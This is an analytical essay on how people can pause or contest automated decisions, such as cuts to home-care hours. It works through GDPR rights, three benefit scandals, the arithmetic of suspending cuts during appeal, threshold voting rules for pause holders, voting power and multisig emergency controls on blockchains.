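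| 21, objection | She has grounds relating to her own situation, and the organisation relies on a public task or its legitimate interests | Processing her data, unless the organisation shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims | Processing that rests on her consent, a contract or a legal duty |
| 22, automated decisions | A decision made solely by automated means affects her legally or in a similarly significant way | Making that decision at all, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented | Decisions in which a person takes a real part; permitted automated decisions, even while she contests them |

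Suppose the woman lived in Europe and the nurse had wrongly recorded that she could get out of bed alone. Under Article 18, she could stop the agency from giving that record to the model until the agency had checked its accuracy. But if the agency had already reduced her hours, the article would not clearly restore them, because it restricts the use of data rather than cancelling decisions. The agency could also claim an important public interest in using the record. It would at least have to warn her before lifting the restriction, according to ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*. If the record was accurate and the model was wrong, she could not use inaccurate data as a ground for the restriction.

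Articles 18 and 21 of the GDPR together come closest to suspending a decision while someone challenges it. Under *Chapter III, Rights of the data subject*, when a person objects to the use of her data, the organisation has to justify continuing. Article 18 restricts its use of the data while it checks whether its reasons outweigh hers. But a benefits agency can often avoid an objection by citing a legal duty, instead of a public task, as its basis for using the data. Only objections to direct marketing can never be overridden, so the right to object gives weaker protection against a cut to someone's care than against advertising.

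Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition that applies before a decision is made. It covers processing "carried out without human intervention", according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The county's caseworkers approve each cut, so the agency would say that the article does not apply. That argument became weaker in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a care-hours figure that caseworkers almost always accept. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result, according to Chapter III, but Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to wait for the outcome. Where a law permits the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

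Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the package would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April compromise among member states kept the prohibition and clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own.

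### Three benefit scandals

The lawsuit that ended Arkansas's use of a home-care algorithm revealed coding mistakes that gave hundreds of people, including some with cerebral palsy, the wrong number of hours of care. Residents could appeal, but the state's notices gave them little to base an appeal on.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began nationally in July 2016, used a simple calculation and no machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half seemed to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier. Challenging the debt did not automatically stop the government from collecting it.

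In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay whole years of childcare allowance, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials examined, and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials made the decisions themselves, and much of the harm came from a harsh reading of the law, so a better model would not have prevented the affair. In 2014 the administration stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing what each parent had done. Some then waited more than a year for an answer to their objections.

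| | Arkansas | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have paused it | The human services department; courts | Ministers and the department; courts | The tax administration and its ministers; courts |
| Who ended the practice | A state judge, in May 2018 | The government, in November 2019, days before a court declared one such debt unlawful | The highest administrative court, in October 2019, by abandoning its own strict reading of the law |
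| Time taken | 28 months | 40 months | About five years after the Eindhoven case |
| People harmed | Several thousand lost hours | About 433,000 faced unlawful debts | The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims |

Suspending decisions when people objected to them would probably have helped most in the Netherlands, where parents lost childcare, jobs and homes while they waited. They would have kept the allowance during the review, and the administration would have had a reason to answer objections quickly. But the courts accepted the strict reading of the law for years, so many parents would have lost their appeals and faced the same demands later.

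From 2017, members of an Australian administrative tribunal ruled for individuals who challenged their debts, finding that averaging income could not prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. By not appealing, it avoided the risk of a higher court publicly ruling against the whole scheme, and so kept the scheme going for more than two years.

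### What it costs to make a cut wait

Suspending cuts during an appeal also means paying people who have no right to the money. Suppose the county cuts $600 a month in support from each of 1,000 people. Two hundred of the cuts are wrong, everyone appeals, and the reviews take two months. If the appeals suspend the cuts, the county pays 800 × $600 × 2 = $960,000 to people whose cuts were correct. The 200 people whose cuts were wrong avoid losing 200 × $600 × 2 = $240,000. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if a dollar lost by someone whose cut was wrong matters more than four times as much as a dollar lost by the county.

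If *p* is the share of contested cuts that are wrong, suspending the cuts during review is justified when a dollar a person loses to a wrongful cut matters more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as a dollar the agency loses. This threshold is nine if 10 percent of contested cuts are wrong, and one if 50 percent are. It does not depend on the size of the cuts or the length of the review.

This makes the dispute over error rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge* more important than it looked. The two sides offered rates from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on which cases they counted. At the lower rate, suspension would be justified only if a dollar mattered at least 29 times as much to the recipient as to the government, while at the higher rate it would be justified even if a dollar mattered somewhat less to the recipient. Only people who appeal get a suspension, so the relevant rate is the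 one among appeals, which favours the higher figure. That figure includes people who won with new medical evidence, however, so a successful appeal doesn't always mean the original decision was careless.

A factor of four is plausible. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, so it would matter four times as much to someone on $15,000 a year as to a taxpayer on $60,000. The British Treasury assumes a somewhat steeper relationship in its guidance on public spending, which would make the factor about six.

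The agency might have spent the $960,000 on disabled people who are waiting for care. In that case each dollar it loses would have gone to someone just as poor, and a factor of four is very hard to justify. This is the Supreme Court's point that the money may come out of the pockets of the deserving, and it is a better argument against suspension than the taxpayer's interest. It depends on where the savings really go, which the county should have to show from its accounts. On the other side, people whose cuts were correct still get some benefit from the extra money. If each dollar they keep counts for fifty cents, the loss falls to $480,000 and the required factor to two.

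### Faster reviews and repayment

Halving the review time to one month would save the agency $480,000 on the correct cuts, so it could spend up to $480 more on each appeal to achieve this without losing money. Speed matters even more to people whose payments are wrongly cut when an appeal does not suspend the cut, because each extra month without money can do more harm than the last. A family may be able to borrow one month's rent, but after four months without money it may lose its home.

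A quick first check can catch many mistakes. According to figures the court cited, about three quarters of reversals in the disability system that Eldridge challenged came at the first stage, where half of the cases took two months or less. The county could have a second nurse review each contested file within two weeks and hold full hearings only for the disputes that remain. Suspending a decision while it is contested gives the agency a reason to pay for that nurse. Without the suspension, delay costs the agency nothing, and the people who want a fast answer don't control staffing.

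Agencies can also reduce their losses by making people repay if they lose their appeals. If the county recovered a quarter of the $960,000, the required factor would drop from four to three. But a resident who appealed would then risk a debt of $1,200, and some people with good cases would give up. The Social Security Administration asks people who lose their disability appeals to return the continued payments, though not the value of any Medicare cover. It can waive the debt if they appealed in good faith. According to its *Fault Determinations for Overpayments due to Benefit Continuation During Medical Cessation Cases* (2024), it assumes that they did unless they failed to cooperate without a good reason. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the letter about the cut mentions the waiver as clearly as the debt.

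### People who never appeal

The assumption that all 1,000 people appeal is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 60 of the 200 wrongly cut people appeal, as do 120 of the other 800. Suspension then costs the agency $144,000 and spares the wrongly cut appellants $72,000. The other 140 wrongly cut people lose a total of $84,000 a month, and no review will end their losses because they didn't appeal. After a year they have lost about $1 million, more than it would have cost to suspend every correct cut in the first example.

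Some of them did not understand the letter, were too ill to answer it, or missed a deadline they didn't know about. Supplemental Security Income, the American benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, gives recipients 60 days to appeal but continues the old payment only if they appeal within ten days of receiving the notice, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Someone who appeals in the third week still gets a review, but her old payment doesn't continue in the meantime unless she has a good reason for the delay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), recipients can also give up continued payment so that they won't have to repay it if they lose, which probably appeals most to those least able to afford the debt.

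The county could protect people who don't object by automatically suspending its largest cuts. For example, it could hold any cut of more than a quarter of someone's hours until a second nurse confirmed it. It could also act on successful appeals, which the Australian department did not do. If several residents win because the model left out care at night, the county should reopen every cut with the same fault.

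The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how many unchallenged cuts are wrong, though, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. In the example, a third of appeals succeed, but only about 17 percent of the unchallenged cuts are wrong. To learn this, the county would have to review some of the cuts that nobody contested. If it picked 80 of them at random, it could expect to find about 14 people who should have kept their care but did not appeal.

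## How many holders should have to agree: the arithmetic

People who never appeal need somebody else to pause their cuts. Suppose the county gives that right to a panel of five: a nurse, a caseworker, the county's lawyer, a resident and a hospital doctor. Each reads every proposed cut and either objects or lets it pass. Under a threshold rule, also called a k-of-n rule, a pause takes effect when at least *k* of the *n* holders agree to it, so the county has to choose *k*. The panel will hold up many correct cuts if one objection is enough, and let many wrong ones through if all five must object.

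### The chance of a halt

Suppose each holder spots a harmful decision with probability 0.8 and wrongly objects to a harmless one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that they judge independently, so when one misses a harmful decision, the others are no more likely to miss it.

Take a harmful cut and a rule that requires three objections. The chance that three particular holders object and the other two do not is 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance of exactly three objections is 0.2048. The same method gives 0.4096 for exactly four and 0.3277 for five. Any of these results halts the cut, so the chance of a halt is their sum, 0.942. In general, if each of *n* holders objects with probability *p*, the chance of a halt is

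P(halt) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from *n*. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the share of harmful decisions that the panel halts, and setting it to 0.1 gives the share of false halts among harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful decisions halted | Harmless decisions halted |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 80% | 10% |
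| One objection from five holders | 99.97% | 41% |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| Four | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring two or three of the five holders to object leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on a sole holder. Requiring all five to object stops far fewer harmful decisions than a sole holder would, even though each of the five catches 80% of them.

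Requiring a majority of nine holders would do better still, halting 98.0 percent of harmful decisions and 0.09 percent of harmless ones. Sah (1991) compares this kind of gain to the Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering, which shows how to build a completely reliable system from enough unreliable parts. Complete reliability takes an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite budget. Even going from five holders to nine would add 1,600 file reviews for the county's 400 cuts.

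The formula also assumes that a holder with four colleagues works as hard as one who is alone. The riders who walked past the stop button near Boston suggest otherwise. Perez cites a study of camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, but a dull file is easier to ignore than a fight. If relying on one another lowered each holder's detection rate from 0.8 to below about 0.67, a majority of five would catch fewer harmful cuts than one reviewer working alone at 0.8. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) makes the general point that an organisation's structure affects the mistakes individuals make as well as how those mistakes combine.

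### Choosing the threshold from the cost of mistakes

Suppose 50 of the 400 cuts are wrong. The percentages then become people.

| Objections needed | Wrong cuts missed | Correct cuts halted | Best rule when a missed halt costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.02 | 143 | More than 359 times a false halt |
| Two | 0.3 | 29 | 10 to 359 times |
| Three | 2.9 | 3 | 0.28 to 10 times |
| Four | 13 | 0.2 | 0.008 to 0.28 times |
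| Five | 34 | Almost none | Less than 0.008 times |

The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. Lowering the threshold from three objections to two saves about 2.6 more people from a wrong cut and holds up about 25.5 more correct cuts, or about ten for each person saved. The county should therefore choose two over three if it thinks a missed halt is more than ten times as bad as a false one. Lowering the threshold again, to one, holds up another 359 correct cuts for each additional person saved. If the county thinks a missed halt is more than about 12,900 times as bad as a false one, it should stop every cut without asking the panel.

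Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the general rule. They modelled firms that approve or reject investment projects, but the mathematics is the same if "approve" means "object". Let *p*₁ be the chance that a holder objects to a harmful decision and *p*₂ the chance that she objects to a harmless one. Then

*L*(*j*) = (*p*₁/*p*₂)ʲ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂))ⁿ⁻ʲ

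is how many times likelier exactly *j* objections are when a decision is harmful than when it is harmless. Let *B* be the share of harmless decisions times the cost of a false halt, divided by the share of harmful decisions times the cost of a missed halt. The best threshold is the smallest *j* for which *L*(*j*) is at least *B*.

For the county's panel, *L*(3) is about 25, so three objections are strong evidence that a cut is wrong. *L*(2) is only 0.70, so two objections out of five are slight evidence that the cut is correct. If it were wrong, more of the panel would probably have objected. Of the cuts that draw exactly two objections, about one in eleven is wrong. Halting them makes sense only if letting the one wrong cut through would do more damage than delaying the ten correct ones.

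The result assumes that the holders have the same goals and equal ability, judge independently, and each report only a yes or a no. Under those conditions, Sah and Stiglitz showed that a simple majority is best when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely and *B* is 1. The threshold should rise as the panel grows, but by less than the number of people added. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a majority as the holders become better judges.

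The best threshold depends as much on how common harmful decisions are as on how bad they are. If only one decision in a thousand were harmful and a missed halt were ten times as bad as a false one, *B* would be about 100 and the panel should require four objections. If harmful decisions were just as rare but could kill someone, and the county judged a missed halt to be 100,000 times as bad as a false one, one objection should be enough. Making a pause shorter or narrower reduces the harm from a false halt, which also lowers the best threshold.

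Someone has to judge how many times worse a missed halt is than a false one. The director may count delayed savings while the resident on the panel counts bedsores, but they can use the formula to work out how large their disagreement must be to change the rule. In the county, someone should choose three objections whether they think a missed halt is twice as bad as a false one or eight times as bad.

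### Chains of approval and lone objectors

Many organisations have no panel. A caseworker who doubts the model tells her supervisor, who may tell the director, who may pause the decision. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. Because every level must agree to a pause, a chain of three has the same chance of halting a decision as a panel of three that must be unanimous. Either would stop 51 percent of harmful cuts and 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

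The one real advantage of a hierarchy is that it needs fewer reviews, because higher levels see only the cases that lower levels pass up. With 50 of the 400 cuts wrong, a chain of three needs about 1.3 reviews per cut, compared with three for a panel of three. This smaller workload may explain why agencies like chains. But with a chain, the county would miss nearly half the wrong cuts, and if each level took a week, the woman facing the loss of 14 hours would use up most of her thirty days waiting.

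The opposite arrangement is a polyarchy, in which any one holder can act alone. Three such holders would stop 99.2 percent of harmful cuts and 27 percent of harmless ones.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the weakness of this arrangement, which it calls the unilateralist's curse. In its model, several agents all want what is best for everyone, and each can take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* agents takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, a single agent would take the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four agents would take it about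 half the time.

The county's 41 percent rate of false halts comes from the same calculation, 1 − 0.9⁵. With ten holders who could each pause alone, the rate would be 65 percent. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or careless, because the most alarmed person decides each case and is often mistaken.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool their evidence before acting. Each can set a higher bar for acting alone, and raise it further the more others could have acted but did not. They can also hold a majority vote, or let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. In their simulation, letting the tallest person decide did almost as well as a more sophisticated method, and a majority vote did better still. The result for the tallest person is a reasonable argument for a sole holder over a group in which anyone may pause.

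Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had deferred to his colleagues, the public would not have learned what the papers contained. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may mainly remember the lone acts that turned out well, and that the vote could include outsiders. They concede that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring behaviour closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, objects that people tend to invoke the idea when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

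That concession matters a great deal for pauses, which most holders already have reasons to avoid. A mistaken pause is also less serious than publishing a secret. But the curse still applies, because one holder may keep pausing a system that another keeps restarting.

### Buying or pressuring a holder

The arithmetic so far assumes that every holder is honest. If a vendor bribes a sole holder never to object, the 80 percent protection she gave falls to zero. If an opponent of the scheme controls her, she pauses every decision.

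A threshold limits what one corrupt or frightened member can do. If a halt requires objections from three of five members and one member never objects, the other four must supply all three. The panel still catches 81.9 percent of harmful decisions (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.819), slightly more than one honest holder would. If one member always objects, only two of the other four need to object by mistake to cause a false halt, and false halts rise from 0.9 to 5.2 percent.

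| Objections needed, of five | Harmful decisions halted if one member never objects | Harmless decisions halted if one member always objects | Members needed to block every pause | Members needed to force a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| Two | 97.3% | 34% | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 81.9% | 5.2% | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 41% | 0.4% | 2 | 4 |
| Five | 0% | 0.01% | 1 | 5 |

In the last two columns, forcing a pause requires control of *k* members, and preventing all pauses requires control of *n* − *k* + 1. A lower threshold makes pauses easier to force and harder to block. With a majority of five, either one requires control of three members.

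These figures apply only if each member has to be influenced separately. If the director writes the performance reviews of the nurse, the caseworker and the lawyer, she can influence three votes at once, enough to block every pause.

### Holders who make the same mistakes

Suppose all five holders rely on the same summary of each file and always vote the same way. Whatever the threshold, they then halt 80 percent of harmful decisions and 10 percent of harmless ones, just as one holder would alone.

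Three such holders are enough to undo a majority rule. If the nurse, the caseworker and the lawyer all follow the vendor's risk report, their three votes decide every case, and the resident and the doctor cannot change the outcome. The panel again performs like a single holder. If only two members vote as one, a three-of-five rule still halts 89.6 percent of harmful decisions and 2.8 percent of harmless ones.

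A shared data source can also hide a mistake from everyone who relies on it. Suppose that in 15 percent of wrong cuts, the assessing nurse failed to record a crucial fact, such as that a man needs turning in bed at night. Nobody reading the file can tell that those cuts are wrong, so no threshold can stop more than 85 percent of wrong cuts. A phone call to the man's daughter could reveal the missing fact, so it would do more good than adding a sixth reader.

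A shared ideology can lead holders to vote the same way even when none of them has missed a fact. Five holders who think the county should fund more visits for people on the waiting list may each read the evidence separately and correctly, and still agree that losing 14 hours a week isn't serious enough to justify a pause.

There is good evidence on how much independence to expect if some of the holders are AI systems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge things such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The measure of independence was a standard statistical formula,

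effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. On the main test φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and five were worth about two. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

The panel of nine was right 72.0 percent of the time on that test, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other tests, the best member clearly beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right only about 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. By the same measure, human annotators supplied between four and six effective votes, which is a reason to keep people on a panel.

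Suppose the county's five holders had the same correlation, so that on 39 percent of files they all follow one source and vote the same way, and on the rest they judge independently. A three-of-five rule would then halt 88.7 percent of harmful decisions instead of 94.2 percent, and 4.4 percent of harmless ones instead of 0.9 percent. The rule would still do better than a sole holder on both counts, but false halts would be about five times as common as they would be if the holders always judged independently.

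Buying models from different companies solves only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate AI reviewers may therefore be less independent of one another.

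A majority vote can overrule a member who is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The majority was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. A low threshold for pausing would let a lone correct reviewer stop a harmful decision that a majority would approve. It would also let every lone false alarm cause a pause, because nothing identifies which reviewer is right.

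The county can measure its own panel's independence with the 40 deliberately wrong recommendations it might already use to test caseworkers. A holder who catches 80 percent of them should miss about eight. If two such holders judge independently, they should both miss the same one or two. If they miss the same eight, they think alike, and the county should replace one of them, even with somebody less accurate. When two colleagues simply copy a holder who catches 80 percent, the majority of the three also catches 80 percent. With two independent colleagues who each catch only 70 percent, the majority would catch 82.6 percent.

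### What agreement costs

A higher threshold takes longer to reach. Suppose all five holders would eventually object to a certain cut, and each takes two days on average to answer, sometimes within the hour and sometimes after a week. If the waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, the first objection arrives after 0.4 days on average, the third after 1.6, the fourth after 2.6, and the fifth after 4.6, two days later than the fourth.

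The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of voting rules on this kind of cost in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a rule before she knows which future decisions will help or hurt her. Other people may impose decisions she dislikes, and this external cost falls as the rule requires more people to agree. But reaching agreement then takes more time and bargaining, so that cost rises. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

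Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity, where it is hardest to get around someone who holds out for concessions. If only three of five people must agree, the others can replace one who makes unreasonable demands. Decision costs are lowest when one person decides everything, as Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They think this is the element of truth in the claim that dictatorships are efficient.

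Yet Buchanan and Tullock also distinguish one named decider from a rule that lets any person decide. If anybody in a town could order road repairs at public expense, people would repair their own streets far too often, because each would enjoy the whole benefit and pay a fraction of the bill. A single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. Residents would likewise pause too often if each of the 400 could pause her own cut indefinitely and without charge. This argument is about self-interested people, but Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about honest people who make mistakes.

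Buchanan and Tullock say that unanimity removes external costs entirely, since nobody agrees to a decision that harms her. This is true only of harm that the group's action causes. If pausing requires unanimity, the rule protects everyone from unwanted pauses but does not protect the woman from a cut to her care hours that goes ahead by default. She would want the cut to require unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity before the community can take away an established right, and give the example of zoning boards that need the neighbours' consent to change how an owner may use land. If existing care hours deserve similar protection, a cut should need nearly everyone's consent, so one or two objections should be enough to pause it.

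Requiring everyone's consent to resume risks underuse. The legal scholar Heller (1998) described this problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, where too many owners can each keep others from using something. It is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which nobody can exclude anybody and the resource is overused. His main example is the shops that stood empty in Moscow after the Soviet Union collapsed. Gathering the scattered rights back together can be "brutal and slow".

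A paused AI system becomes an anticommons if every holder must agree to restart it. If five honest holders each independently recognise a harmless system 90 percent of the time, all five will agree to restart it only 59 percent of the time. Under Heller's argument, some may also refuse because refusing is profitable. His argument assumes that bargaining is difficult, since owners who could bargain easily would pay one another to give way. With a safety pause, however, a vendor that paid a reviewer to lift it would be bribing her. Majority rule or an expiry date would counter hold-up without anyone having to buy consent.

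### Weighted votes

Some bodies give their members different numbers of votes, but a member's votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1964 the six members of the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion. One of them and all three smaller members could not, because together they had at most 56 votes (31 + 21 + 2 + 2). The member with 21 votes, 18 percent of the total, could therefore never change a result.

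John Banzhaf, a lawyer, proposed a way to measure this. A member is pivotal if the motion passes with her vote and fails without it. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) defines her Banzhaf power as the chance that she is pivotal when every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Each member's Banzhaf index is her power divided by the total for all members, so the indices sum to 100 percent.

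Suppose the county sets up a council to decide whether to suspend the whole model. The agency, the county board and the state health department have three votes each, the residents' association has one, and a suspension needs six. For any one member, the other three can vote in eight ways. The agency's vote decides the outcome in four of these, when exactly one of the other two large members votes yes. The residents' association has 10 percent of the votes but never decides the outcome, because two large members already have six votes and one large member plus the association has only four.

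| Situation | Agency | County board | State health department | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Index, six votes needed | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Index, seven votes needed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Agency and board vote together, six needed | 100% together | | 0% | 0% |
| Agency and board vote together, seven needed | 60% together | | 20% | 20% |

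Raising the requirement by one vote gives the residents as much power as the agency. But if the agency and the board always vote together, perhaps because the board appoints the director, they control the council outright at six votes. New York's highest court made the same point in 1967, when it said that a legislator with 60 percent of the votes has 100 percent of the power if a simple majority is enough (quoted in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, Spatt 1993). The county should therefore calculate the index by who controls each vote, much as it should count its suppliers by the model and cloud host they share.

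The Banzhaf index has a serious flaw when a rule requires a large majority, because a member with a low index may still be able to block decisions alone. De Raaij and colleagues give the example of Victor, a town with 14.1 percent of the population of Ontario County, New York. One of them had to find voting weights that matched each town's Banzhaf power to its population. For decisions that need three quarters of the votes, the calculation gave Victor 26.5 percent of the weight, enough to block any of them alone, yet its index was still about 14 percent. The United States holds 17.5 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, where some decisions require 85 percent. It can block those decisions alone, but its index is only 6.5 percent.

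The distortion arises because the index assumes that everyone votes by tossing a coin. Coin tosses almost never produce an 85 percent majority, so the index gives little weight to the situations in which a veto matters. De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming instead that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the required majority, which makes votes near that threshold common. In their tests on real counties, this greatly reduced the distortion.

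The US Supreme Court objected to the index more broadly in 1989, calling it "an unrealistic approach" to deciding whether citizens have an equal voice. Real members form alliances and share sources of information, which the index leaves out unless someone adds them. Before relying on it, the county should list every party that can block a suspension alone. At seven votes, the agency and the board can block one together, which an index of 60 percent does not show.

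## Shared pause powers already in use: councils, multiple signatures and time limits

The county's council would still need somebody to count its votes and carry out the result. Software can do both on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many independent computers keep synchronized. Programs called smart contracts control billions of dollars on blockchains, and a fault in one can let a thief steal all its funds within minutes. Many projects therefore let a small group stop their contracts in an emergency. These projects publish their rules, and their failures are hard to hide.

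### How a multi-signature control works

A multi-signature control, or multisig, carries out an instruction only when enough people on a fixed list have signed it. If the county used a three-of-five multisig to suspend its model, it would work like this:

1. Each of the five holders creates a secret key on a small device and keeps it. The control stores five matching public keys, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.
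2. One holder writes an exact instruction, such as "send no assessments to the model for fourteen days", and signs it. The instruction carries a serial number, so nobody can use the same approvals twice.
3. The others phone her on a number they already have, to make sure that the request is hers. They check on their own devices what the instruction does, and two of them sign.
4. The control tests the signatures against the public keys. Once it has three valid ones from different holders, it cuts the program's access to the model.
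5. It publishes the instruction, the signers and the time in a record that nobody can edit.

The director could not miscount these votes or ignore them. But the control checks only whether the signatures are genuine, and people can sign the wrong instruction. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page its staff used to review transfers. The page showed a routine payment while the staff were approving a different one. Adding signers would not have helped if they had all looked at the same page.

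An attacker who controls enough keys has all the powers of their owners. On 1 April 2026, somebody took over the administrative powers of the security council at Drift, a trading platform, and stole about $280 million (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*). Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people rather than broken any code (Bloomberg, 2026, *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi*). Drift said the attack involved "durable nonces", which keep a signed instruction valid until someone uses it. Such instructions normally expire within a minute or two. Approvals should therefore expire quickly. It also helps to limit emergency keys to pausing, because a thief who steals one can interrupt a service but can't empty it.

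Signers also go missing. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, can remove inactive council members while keeping its 75 percent threshold, as Lewellen explains in a guide from the security firm OpenZeppelin. If two of eight members disappear, all six who remain would have to sign, but once the two are removed, five signatures are enough. The lending project Compound takes a simpler approach, holding a fire drill every quarter and paying seven of its signers $1,500 a month each, according to cylon and PGov (2025), in *Renewing the Community Multisig*.

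The hardest weakness to see from outside is that a group's members all answer to one sponsor. When the Scroll network planned to replace its security council with a single multisig, a participant in the forum discussion *Governance Update* objected that Scroll itself seemed to control the new group, and asked who the signers were and how many had to agree. On Arbitrum, another Ethereum network, council decisions need nine of twelve votes, so any four members can block one. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* recommends electing no more than three members from the same organisation.

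### Four ways to split emergency powers

Optimism makes pausing much easier than resuming. Under its *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, a "pause deputy" can stop withdrawals alone but cannot restart them. Only the security council can lift the pause early. Otherwise it expires after three months, and nobody can start another until the council resets the control. However, a deputy could pause one network and then, just before that pause ended, pause all of them, so withdrawals could be stopped for up to six months. Software changes need the agreement of both the council and the Optimism Foundation. The stricter rule for software changes makes sense, because a mistaken pause delays people's withdrawals while a bad software change could lose their money for good. Still, six months is a long time for people to be without their money, and the council can reset the time limit as often as it likes.

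Compound's *Governance* lists five functions that its pause guardian can stop separately, including deposits, withdrawals and the seizure of collateral from borrowers whose loans are no longer safe. A group called the community multisig holds the guardian role. The same command starts and ends a pause, so resuming is no harder than pausing, and pauses do not expire. Changing the protocol's settings is much slower because it requires a vote of token holders and a seven-day wait, according to OpenZeppelin's *Compound case study*.

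Pausing only some functions can also hurt a particular person. If the guardian stopped deposits but not seizures of collateral while prices were falling, a borrower could not add collateral to save her loan. In the developers' discussion *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, an engineer worried that an adversary could time a pause to harm someone in this way, and so preferred to require two signatures rather than one.

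On Arbitrum, nine of the twelve council members must approve any emergency action or ordinary change. Emergency actions take effect at once, while ordinary changes wait eight days, then through a period for challenges, then three more days, so that users who object have time to withdraw their money. The council must publish a report after every emergency action. But its emergency power covers any software change as well as pauses, so Arbitrum depends more on its council's judgment than Optimism does on its deputy's.

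Sky, formerly MakerDAO, used to let a minority of its token holders shut down the whole system. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that they had to deposit a minimum number of tokens between them, and that they permanently lost what they deposited even if the total fell short. This discouraged frivolous attempts, but people trying to stop a corrupt majority could also lose their tokens for nothing, because the majority could disable the mechanism before they reached the minimum. In May 2025, Sky proposed raising the minimum to infinity (Sky, 2025), and it now lists the mechanism as deprecated. The same proposal added a tool that lets token holders cancel a decision during the 48 hours before it takes effect. The tool can stop a mistake, but cancelling takes a vote, so it gives a minority little protection from a determined majority.

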